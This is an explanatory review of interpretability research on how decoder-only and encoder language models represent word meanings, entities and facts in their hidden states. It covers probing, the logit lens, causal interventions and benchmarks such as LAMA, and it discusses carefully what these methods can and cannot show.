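# Semantic and Entity Information in the Internal States of Decoder-Only Language Models: The Evidence

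## How a decoder-only model processes text, and what it means to recover information from it

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design from 2017 that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and revises those vectors layer by layer. A decoder-only model, such as GPT or Llama, is a transformer that predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Its designers choose the architecture and the training data, but training determines what the numbers in the vectors represent and produces no record of what they mean.

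Researchers have been trying for about a decade to work out what the vectors inside language models represent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces this effort to studies from 2015, which looked for grammar and meaning in word vectors that were fixed for each word. Researchers then studied translation networks, and later BERT, a model that Google published in 2018. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that surveys of the field centered on BERT and its relatives until the success of decoder-only models drew attention to those. Researchers keep asking whether the vectors carry the meanings of words, and whether they carry the identity of the people, places and things that a text mentions, along with facts about them. The answers depend on how these models move information around and on what "carry" means.

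### From prompt to prediction

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" to study how models recall facts. The Space Needle is an observation tower in Seattle, so "Seattle" is the right next word.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) reran the example on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and a list of about 50,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits the prompt into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "downtown". The name takes up four of them, and neither half of "Needle" means anything useful here. Such splits are common. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern",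 which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". If a model has anything like a meaning for "northeastern" or "Space Needle", it has to assemble that meaning from tokens that don't individually contain it.

Each token then receives a starting vector, its embedding, which depends on the token and on its position in the text. GPT-2 XL passes the seven vectors through 48 layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, so this short prompt produces 336 of them, not counting the embeddings. At every position, layer l computes its hidden state from the one below by addition:

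h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l−1) is the state from the previous layer, a(l) is the output of the attention heads, and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward layer. The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the vectors before each component.

The attention term brings in information from other positions. Suppose a head is updating the state at "downtown". It multiplies that state by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the state at each position it can attend to by another learned matrix to get a key. It scores each position by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key and dividing by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then transforms the states with further learned matrices and adds their weighted sum to the state at "downtown". If "le" has a weight of 0.8, most of what the head adds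 is a transformed copy of the state at "le". The term a(l) is the sum of what all the heads in the layer add.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately and takes nothing from the neighbors:

m(l) = W_out · σ(W_in · (h(l−1) + a(l)))

The matrix W_in maps the state to a longer vector, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry of that vector, and W_out maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe a popular view of this computation as a lookup, in which a neuron's input weights respond to some pattern in the state and its output weights are the vector the neuron adds when that pattern is present.

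Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer transforms it in place, though the details vary by model. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, runs the two components in parallel, so its feed-forward layer takes only h(l−1) as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists later variants, including more efficient forms of attention in Llama 3 and feed-forward layers that DeepSeek-V3 divides among many "experts". The additive rule has survived these changes, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still uses it to describe a standard transformer language model.

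Because every step is an addition, the final state at a position is a sum. In GPT-2 XL, the sum has 97 terms: the embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 feed-forward outputs. The states at layer 10 and layer 48 therefore have the same number of dimensions and differ only by what the layers in between have added. This is why researchers can apply one tool across many layers or move a state from one run into another. Information can still be lost, because a later component can write a vector that cancels an earlier one.

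To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final state at the last position by an output matrix with a column for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. In Arora's run, "Seattle" received 97.6 percent, followed by "Bellev", the start of "Bellevue", with 0.28 percent and "Portland" with 0.22 percent. The model computes this prediction only from the final state at "downtown", the last token. The embedding of "downtown" contains no information about towers, so any information the model uses from the name must reach this position through attention.

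### The causal mask and the last token of a name

In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When a head computes scores for a position, the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and softmax turns that into a weight of zero. For example, "Space" can draw on "The" and itself but not on "Need", which comes later.

An encoder model such as BERT has no such mask, so every position can attend to the whole text on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the smaller of their two main models the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to allow comparison, and they describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the masking of attention. BERT needs a different kind of training, because two-way attention would give the model access to each word it had to predict. Devlin and colleagues therefore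 selected 15 percent of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained BERT to restore the originals from the surrounding text. A decoder doesn't need this step because its mask already prevents it from attending to the token it must predict.

A hidden state in a decoder-only model cannot depend on later tokens. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The states over the first three words are identical in both, so averaging the states to represent each sentence overstates how similar the sentences are. Springer, Kotha and colleagues instead fed each text to the model twice and took the states from the second copy, where even the early tokens can attend to the complete first copy. On Mistral-7B, without further training,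 this raised the average score on a set of standard text-comparison tasks by nearly 10 points. Removing the causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens, is a less dependable option. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that many decoder-only models do not benefit from it.

The mask prevents the model from using a whole name before the name's last token. At "Space" in "Space Needle", the text could still continue as *Space Jam* or a space station, as Feucht and colleagues observe, so the model has no basis for adding facts about Seattle. The state at "le", the last subject token, is the first that can draw on all four tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) concentrated on this position for that reason in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

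This argument shows only what is possible. A model may identify a thing before its name ends. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the tokens "The", "E" and "iff", after which there is little doubt that the Eiffel Tower is coming. Similarly, an earlier paragraph about Seattle's skyline could make "Space" enough to identify the Space Needle. In "New York Times", however, the state at "York" cannot reflect that the name will turn out to be a newspaper's, so researchers can label the "last subject token" only once they know where the name ends. The mask also allows later tokens, such as "is", to collect information from the whole name. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually gather their information about a subject at its last token.

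Because of the mask, the state at "le" is the same whether the text continues "is in downtown" or "opened to the public in". If that state contains the tower's location, it does so before the text turns to location.

### Meanings, entities and facts

Semantic information here means the meaning of a word in its context, the category of the thing it stands for, and that thing's attributes. Barez and colleagues use the common example of "bank" to distinguish a word from a concept. The word may stand for a financial institution or the side of a river, while the concept of a financial institution stays the same across the texts in which it occurs. In a decoder, how much of this information a state can hold depends on word order. In "She rowed to the bank", the earlier words indicate the riverside sense, so the state at "bank" can encode it. In "The bank of the river", "river" comes after "bank",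 so the sense can only be resolved at a later token.

Entity information concerns a particular thing. It includes which thing a mention refers to and what the model has learned about that thing. "The Space Needle" and a later "it" may refer to the same tower, while "Washington" may refer to a president, a state or a city. Semantic and entity information overlap, since being a tower is both a category and a fact about the Space Needle, but one can be present without the other. For example, a state could encode that a name refers to a city without distinguishing Lyon from Leeds.

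Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" gives the subject and relation, and in this literature a model "knows" the fact if it produces the object. Geva and colleagues call the object the "attribute" and count the model's first predicted token as the answer, even when it is only a fragment, like "Wash" for Washington. Completing one prompt correctly is a weak sense of knowing. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording the prompt changed some factual predictions but not others.

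Recovering a triple also requires showing that its parts are linked. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes finding a concept, such as *cat*, from finding a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*, and observes that standard probes do the former. A state might contain traces of both the Space Needle and Seattle merely because the text has mentioned both, so finding these traces would not show that the state links them by "located in".

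### Three senses of "recoverable"

If someone reports that the location of the Space Needle is recoverable from the state at "le" in layer 20, they could mean any of three things.

Recovering a landmark's location from a model could mean decoding it with an outside tool. The researcher collects hidden states for many landmarks, labels each with its city, and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on landmarks it did not see in training, the states contain something that tracks location. But the model and the probe are trained separately, and Belinkov's central objection is that the procedure doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe has found. The score also depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. Probes extract a surprising amount of information even from networks with random weights, so a high score means little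 without a baseline. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for that probe.

The report could also mean that the state expresses the location in the model's own output vocabulary. To test this, the researcher multiplies the state by the model's output matrix, as if layer 20 were the last, and looks for "Seattle" among the top-scoring tokens. This method, called the logit lens, requires no training, so there is no probe that could have learned the answer by itself. But the model applies its output matrix only to final states, and Barez and colleagues caution that earlier layers may organize information in another format. The location could therefore be in the state even if "Seattle" is missing from the list. They add that if "Seattle" does appear, the result is still a correlation and doesn't show what the rest of the network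 does with the state.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the location information in this state to produce its answer. To support that claim, a researcher has to intervene in the model's computation. Causal tracing corrupts the subject in the input, then restores single states to see which of them bring the answer back. Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another. A third technique erases a property from the states and measures how the predictions change.

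*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure on BERT and showed that a probe can decode information that the model makes little use of when predicting words. A linear probe on the final states could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. After that information was erased, BERT still predicted 94 percent of words correctly. But erasing information about named-entity labels, which mark a word as part of the name of a person, place and so on, lowered accuracy from 94 to 83 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 2 points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure harmed BERT's predictions.

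The exact sizes of those drops may be unreliable. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the erasure method with two newer ones and found it less precise; in two cases out of three, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the targeted ones. Imprecise erasure also damages unrelated information, which makes the targeted property look more important than it is. This casts more doubt on the drop for entity labels than on the null result for phrase beginnings. The null result does not rule out a role for phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process them there and no longer use them by the last layer. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a model's answer may survive an erasure because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere.

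Some methods do not fit neatly under any one of these readings. When a language model describes what a state contains, the description can show that the information was available to a very powerful decoder. But the decoder may also have reconstructed the original text from the state and worked out the answer from that text, a failure that Barez and colleagues report as common. Editing a model's weights until it places the Space Needle in Paris is an intervention that shows those weights can control the answer, but it does not by itself show what the state at "le" contained before the edit.

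## The earlier evidence from encoder models such as BERT

Researchers looked for semantic and entity information in BERT before decoder-only models became the main object of study. BERT comes in two sizes, BERT-base with 12 layers and 110 million parameters and BERT-large with 24 layers and 340 million. Most of the work on their hidden states dates from 2019 to 2022. The findings don't necessarily apply to GPT or Llama, because BERT has no causal mask, so its hidden state at "bank" in "The bank of the river" can contain information from the later word "river".

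### From syntax to semantics

Older language-processing software worked in stages. It tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, labeled named entities, worked out semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally resolved coreference (which mentions refer to the same thing). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

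They trained a separate probe for each of eight labeling tasks and kept BERT's weights frozen. Each probe received only the states for one or two marked spans of words. For coreference, it might receive the states for "the hurt man" and "him" and have to predict whether the two refer to the same person. Any information it used from the rest of the sentence therefore had to be in those states already.

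Each probe read a weighted sum of the states from all layers:

h_i = γ · Σ s(l) · h_i(l)

Here h_i(l) is the state of token i at layer l, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s(l) add up to one. Tenney and colleagues trained these weights together with the rest of the probe, so a large s(l) marks a layer that helped with the task. The sum of l · s(l) over the layers gives the task's average layer. As a second measure, they trained a series of probes, the first on layer 0 alone, the next on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each extra layer raised the score.

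In BERT-large, both measures placed part-of-speech tags earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, whereas semantic information was spread across the network. For entity types, such as person or organization, many labels were predicted correctly at layer 1, but others needed much higher layers.

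The two measures gave different depths, however. For many tasks, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics. The order also holds only on average, and individual sentences depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled "toronto" as a place, then switched to an organization (the sports team) after the semantic-role probe had identified it as the thing that "he" smoked. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", they first labeled "today" as a date and later as part of a TV network's name. A decoder could not make this correction at "today", because "blacked out" comes later in the sentence.

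Later work gives reason to doubt that this order holds in general. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to recover the input token from the hidden states at each layer. Recovery did not fall steadily with depth, and the paper warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from word forms to meaning.

### Word senses and word meanings

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied the meanings of individual words, which none of the eight tasks tested. They retrieved 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing "die", plotted BERT-base's states at that word in two dimensions, and saw separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, position also varied with the number of people dying.

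To measure the effect, they averaged the states for each sense of a word in a hand-labeled training set, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. ELMo, an earlier model that is not a transformer, scored 70.1, and always choosing a word's most common sense scored 64.8. So the states separate senses, more clearly in each higher layer, but a method that ignores context gets most of the same score. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) describes a similar experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues, which compared each occurrence with its nearest labeled neighbors and set records on two standard test sets.

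Coenen and colleagues also looked for a subspace of the 768 dimensions that would hold word sense. A trained projection down to 128 dimensions kept accuracy at 71.2 percent, which they read as support for such a subspace. But a random projection of the same size reached 69.6 percent, so most of the result comes from redundancy in the states. The trained projection had a clearer advantage at 16 dimensions, with 65.3 percent against 61.0.

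Their last experiment tested how added context changes a word's state. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the final layer, the share of words whose state was closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.4 to 8.2 percent. Joining a random sentence had no such effect. BERT's states evidently pick up meaning from nearby uses of the same word, even irrelevant ones. In a decoder, only the word in the second sentence of each pair could be affected this way.

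In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) studied what words mean across all their uses, rather than their sense in a particular context. They covered English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. For each language, they took the 100,000 most frequent words and a BERT-base model trained on that language. In the most successful setup, they averaged a word's states across up to 100 sentences to get a single vector. They tested these vectors on five tasks, including word similarity, analogies and finding translations.

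The early layers did best. On English word similarity, the correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.513 in layer 1, fell to 0.361 in layer 9 and recovered slightly to 0.390 in layer 12. In every language and task for which Vulić and colleagues report single layers, the best layer was between 1 and 5. Averaging several low layers worked even better, so the information is not confined to one of them. The token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already scored 0.503 on English similarity, so BERT's layers added very little, at least on that task.

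Coenen and colleagues found word senses most distinct in the top layers, while Vulić and colleagues found general word meaning in the lower layers. These results are compatible because states in higher layers depend more on context, which makes them better for telling senses apart but worse for representing a word's general meaning. Averaging a word's states over many sentences cancels out whatever is specific to each sentence.

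### Which thing a mention refers to

Recognizing that "him" and "the hurt man" are the same person requires linking different positions in the text, and attention is the component that can do this. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a classifier without further training. For each mention, they checked whether the word the head gave the most weight belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing.

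One head in layer 5 chose the right mention 65 percent of the time, although nobody had trained it for coreference. Choosing the nearest other mention was right 27 percent of the time, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word 52 percent, and using a small set of hand-written rules 69 percent. The head's advantage over word matching was largest for descriptive noun phrases, where it scored 58 percent and word matching scored 40 percent. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms as well as repeated words.

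These are accuracy figures on a labeled dataset, so the criticism in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) that many attention studies relied on pictures of cherry-picked examples doesn't apply to them. But they don't show that BERT's predictions depend on this head, because a head can put a lot of weight on a token with little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which marks the end of a stretch of text. Their gradient measurements indicated that changing this attention barely alters BERT's output.

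Coreference links mentions within a text, whereas entity linking matches a mention to an entry in an outside list. Broscheit (2020), in *Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking*, treated entity linking as classifying each token. A classifier on top of BERT-base assigned each token one of 700,000 Wikipedia entities or none. In a sentence about Asgard, for example, it had to classify "Thor" as the comic-book character, the film or something else.

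Broscheit compared three training schemes, each ending with further training on a standard set of news articles. Without earlier training on Wikipedia, the system scored an F1 of 49.6 on the test articles. When he first trained the classifier on Wikipedia links while keeping BERT frozen, the score rose to 64.7. When he trained BERT on Wikipedia along with the classifier, it reached 74.8. He attributes the first increase to entity knowledge that plain BERT already had and the second to knowledge it lacked until it was trained on Wikipedia.

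The first increase is a generous estimate. The classifier learned a separate vector for each entity from millions of Wikipedia passages, so for an unambiguous name it could succeed even if the state recorded only the words of the name. In the frozen condition, Broscheit also unfroze all but the lowest parts of BERT for the final training on news articles, so the condition is less strict than its name suggests.

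### Filling in the blanks

Identifying an entity doesn't require knowing any facts about it. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced a test of factual knowledge called LAMA (for "language model analysis"). They turned each subject-relation-object triple into a sentence with a blank for the object, as in "Dante was born in ___", and counted the fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. The answers had to be single tokens, and every model chose from the same list of about 21,000. The test used BERT's own output layer on its final state at the blank, with no trained probe, so it measures which facts the model can produce but doesn't locate the information inside it.

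For comparison, Petroni and colleagues computed the score for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. They also ran a conventional program that extracts facts from text on sentences known to contain the answers. They used a lenient matching rule, so some of the program's errors did not count against it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Facts | Most frequent answer | Extraction program | BERT-base | BERT-large |
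|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 4.6 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Wikidata, all 41 relations | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

BERT-large roughly matched a program that was given the relevant sentences, which surprised people at the time, but the result is less impressive beside the constant-answer scores in the first column. Across the 41 Wikidata relations, BERT-large beat a constant answer by only about 10 points, and on many-to-many relations, such as which countries have diplomatic ties, by about 2. On dates of birth it did worse than a constant answer. It did best on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where a constant answer is rarely correct, but there were only two such relations,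 covering 937 facts.

Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned which words often occur together without understanding the sentences that state the facts. BERT-large did better when the object of a fact was common in its training text, but the subject's frequency made no such difference. Petroni and colleagues left out GPT and GPT-2, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) argues that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate models trained to predict the next token.

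### Guessing from names and prompts

BERT-large's predictions for Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, with almost equal scores. Florence is correct, but someone who had never heard of Conti could have guessed the same cities from his name. *E-BERT* (Poerner et al., 2019) argues that the LAMA benchmark can't distinguish reasoning from a name from remembering a fact, because guesses based on names are often right. For example, people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian.

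LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is a harder version of LAMA, made by removing questions in two steps. First, a string filter deleted questions in which the name gives the answer away, such as "London Jazz Festival is located in ___". For questions about people, a second filter used BERT's own predictions about parts of the name. If BERT predicted that "Jean" or "Marais" was a common French name, the filter removed the question about the French actor Jean Marais, because BERT could have answered it from the name alone. *BERT-kNN* (2020), which added a Wikipedia search to BERT, scored about 10 points higher than plain BERT on LAMA and beat it by a larger margin on LAMA-UHN. Plain BERT was trained on Wikipedia but failed to recall what the search found, so the paper concludes that BERT's knowledge is mainly guessing.

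A prompt can also help a model in ways unrelated to the subject. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao et al., 2021) examined this prompt bias and the models' reliance on the type of answer. The words "was born in" suggest a place as the answer, so a model that names a common city will sometimes be right whoever the subject is. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites a related hypothesis from Dufter and colleagues, that the models in effect pick the word of the right type whose embedding is most similar to the subject's.

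The wording of a prompt can also make a model seem to know less than it does. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", which may get a worse answer than "Obama worked as a ___". According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), researchers raised BERT's LAMA scores considerably by varying the wording, so a single prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model can recall. These improvements do not settle the dispute, however, because a better prompt may also help the model guess correctly.

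This criticism applies least to the results on capitals. The name "Germany" might suggest a German city, but it doesn't favor Berlin over Hamburg, and giving the same answer to every question would almost always be wrong. BERT had therefore learned some specific pairings of subject and object. LAMA can't show whether it had learned them as facts or as words that often occur together.

### Looking for facts inside BERT

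LAMA tests only the final layer. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, extended it to all 12 layers of BERT-base. BERT's output layer works only on final states, so they kept BERT frozen and trained a new output layer for each layer on Wikipedia text. The last layer's predictions were correct for 29 percent of the Wikidata facts, while at least one layer's prediction was correct for 34 percent. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", Philadelphia was the top prediction at layer 10 but ranked 26th at the last layer.

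Wallat and colleagues conclude that BERT holds facts in its intermediate layers and loses some of them before the last layer. But counting a fact as known if any of the 12 layers retrieves it would raise the total even if the extra successes were luck. A stricter comparison uses the accuracy for each relation as a whole. By that measure, only about three of the 41 relations (7 percent) did better in an earlier layer than in the last. For most relations, accuracy rose steeply after layer 8. Wallat and colleagues note that part of that rise may reflect the task, because the last layers specialize in filling blanks. The new output layers used as probes have about 24 million parameters each, so they may also have learned some of the facts themselves.

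Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went from layers to single neurons and, unlike Wallat and colleagues, intervened on them. They worked with 27,738 facts and about nine differently worded prompts for each relation. For every neuron in BERT-base's feed-forward layers, at the position of the blank, they calculated a score:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫ ∂P(α · w̄)/∂w dα, with α running from 0 to 1

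Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. In practice, they raised the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up its effect on P. To discard neurons that responded to a particular wording, they kept only the high-scoring neurons shared by most prompts for the same fact. That left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864, mostly in the top layers.

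Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. This is evidence that BERT uses the neurons to produce the answer, which neither LAMA nor a probe can provide. But most of the probability remained after the neurons were set to zero, so they can't be the only place where BERT holds the fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons may respond to "capital of" and not to Ireland or Dublin in particular.

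Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing the output weights of each selected neuron. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34 percent of cases, while the same change to random neurons never succeeded. This difference may reflect which neurons were active at the blank. The selected neurons are active there, so anything written into their output weights gets added to the state. Random neurons may have been inactive, in which case their new weights would have contributed almost nothing. The edit shows that the selected neurons can push BERT toward an answer, but not that they store the fact.

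### Entities whose state changes

A model can guess from a name only if it could have met the thing named in training. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) avoided such guessing by using invented situations. In one dataset, a text gave the contents of several beakers and then a series of instructions to pour, mix or drain them. In the other, a player moved around a text-based game, opening chests and picking up keys. Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether hidden states reflected the situation at the end of the text, including changes that the text did not state outright.

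Li and colleagues studied BART and T5, which are encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the whole input with two-way attention, as BERT does, and a separate decoder generates text while attending to the encoder's states. They first trained each model further to predict the next instruction or game move, then froze it. Finally, they trained a linear probe to judge statements such as "the second beaker has 2 green" from the encoder's states at the words describing that beaker.

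With T5, the probe got the full contents of a beaker right 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for assuming that nothing had changed since the start and 64.9 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. In the game, the probe correctly described 96.9 percent of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 74.5 percent with random weights. It got every detail of a situation right only 14.3 percent of the time for the beakers and 53.8 percent for the game. Most of the ability came from the models' original training on ordinary text, since T5 still scored 74.1 percent without the extra training on beaker texts.

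The beaker probe recovered each beaker's final contents from the states at its opening description. This is possible only with two-way attention. In a decoder-only model, any updated contents would have to appear in the states at later tokens.

Li and colleagues checked where the information was located by trying to read one thing's state from the words for another. This test is similar to the control tasks that other researchers use to see what a probe can learn by itself. For beakers, the probe barely beat guessing the most common contents. In the game, the probe's score on T5 fell by only 1.4 points, so information about the chest was nearly as easy to find in the words for the key.

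They also tested whether the models use these states. They took one text that empties the first beaker and another that empties the second, then copied the second beaker's states from the second text into the first. The resulting mixture, which no actual text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75 percent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 percent for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 58 percent, compared with 20 and 16. This connects the information the probe could read to what the model wrote next. However, the test used computer-generated instructions and a handful of beakers, and it does not show whether the models' ordinary mistakes come from errors in these states.

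## What trained probes find in hidden states

Li, Nye and Andreas used a trained linear probe on T5's encoder to recover the contents of beakers described in text. Researchers have since trained such probes on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and other decoder-only models, mostly with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They have looked for the sense of a word, what a name refers to, facts about that thing, and signs of how much the model has learned about it. The probes often score high, but some of each score may come from the probe itself rather than the model's states.

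### How a linear probe works

To test whether the hidden states of Llama 2 encode where places are, a researcher can run n place names through the model and save the hidden state at the last token of each name, all from the same layer. These states form the n rows of a matrix X with d columns, where d is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version. A second matrix, Y, holds the latitude and longitude of each place. The probe is a matrix W with d rows and two columns, and its predictions are XW, so each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state.

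A common way to find the weights is ridge regression, which picks the W that minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training names, and the second penalizes large weights. With X and Y centered on zero, the minimum has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix. With one-dimensional states, the formula reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), so a larger λ pulls the weight toward zero. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training names. The researcher tries several values of λ and keeps the one that gives the best predictions for training names left out of the fit.

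The researcher then scores the probe on new names. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. For categories, such as "person" or "place", the probe computes one weighted sum per category and turns these sums into probabilities with a softmax. No formula gives the best weights for this version directly, so she trains it in small steps.

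### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can memorize a label for each word if the hidden state reveals which word is at a position, even if the state encodes nothing else about the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

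Suppose two probes classify words as animals or tools. In the control task, each word's label is assigned by coin toss, making "dog" a tool, "hammer" a tool and "cat" an animal. The test set has 100 items, of which 80 are words from the training set and 20 are new. A probe that memorized every training word would get the 80 right and guess about half of the 20 correctly, for a control score of about 90 percent. Probe A scores 94 percent on the real task and 58 percent on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 36 points. Probe B scores 96 and 90 percent, so its selectivity is 6 points. Probe B is more accurate, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorizing words.

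Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for parts of speech and for a control task that gives each word type a random label. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The best layer can also depend on which measure is used. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

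*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.5 percent on a control task and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper pointed the other way. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that a high control score comes from the probe alone. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as a sign that the result is ambiguous, which seems right, but low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing.

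### Word senses in Llama 2

In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) took pairs of sentences that share a word and tested whether a 32-layer Llama 2 model's hidden states could be used to tell if the word has the same meaning in both. For each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the word's two states and answered "same" if it exceeded a threshold. They set the thresholds on 638 pairs and tested them on 1,400 others. Because the method fits only one number per layer, it has hardly any capacity to learn the task by itself.

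Llama 2's accuracy peaked at 63.6 percent in layer 11 and then declined, but in the last layer it was still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. BERT-large reached 71.0 percent at layer 22 of 24, and people score about 80 percent. Part of Llama 2's deficit comes from the causal mask. Its accuracy was lower for verbs (58.7 percent) than for nouns (66.8 percent), and Liu and colleagues point out that the verbs more often came at the start of the sentence, with no earlier context. Giving the model each sentence twice and reading the second copy raised overall accuracy to 68.1 percent and moved the peak to layer 8.

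Liu and colleagues conclude that lower layers represent the current word and higher layers increasingly represent the next one, which would explain why a word's meaning becomes harder to read in higher layers. They also examined the token just before the target word in the repeated sentence. The states there distinguished the target's senses steadily better with depth, although the model had not yet reached the target in that copy. Their conclusion fits the difference between BERT's training and Llama 2's, but they tested only one decoder, and only in English.

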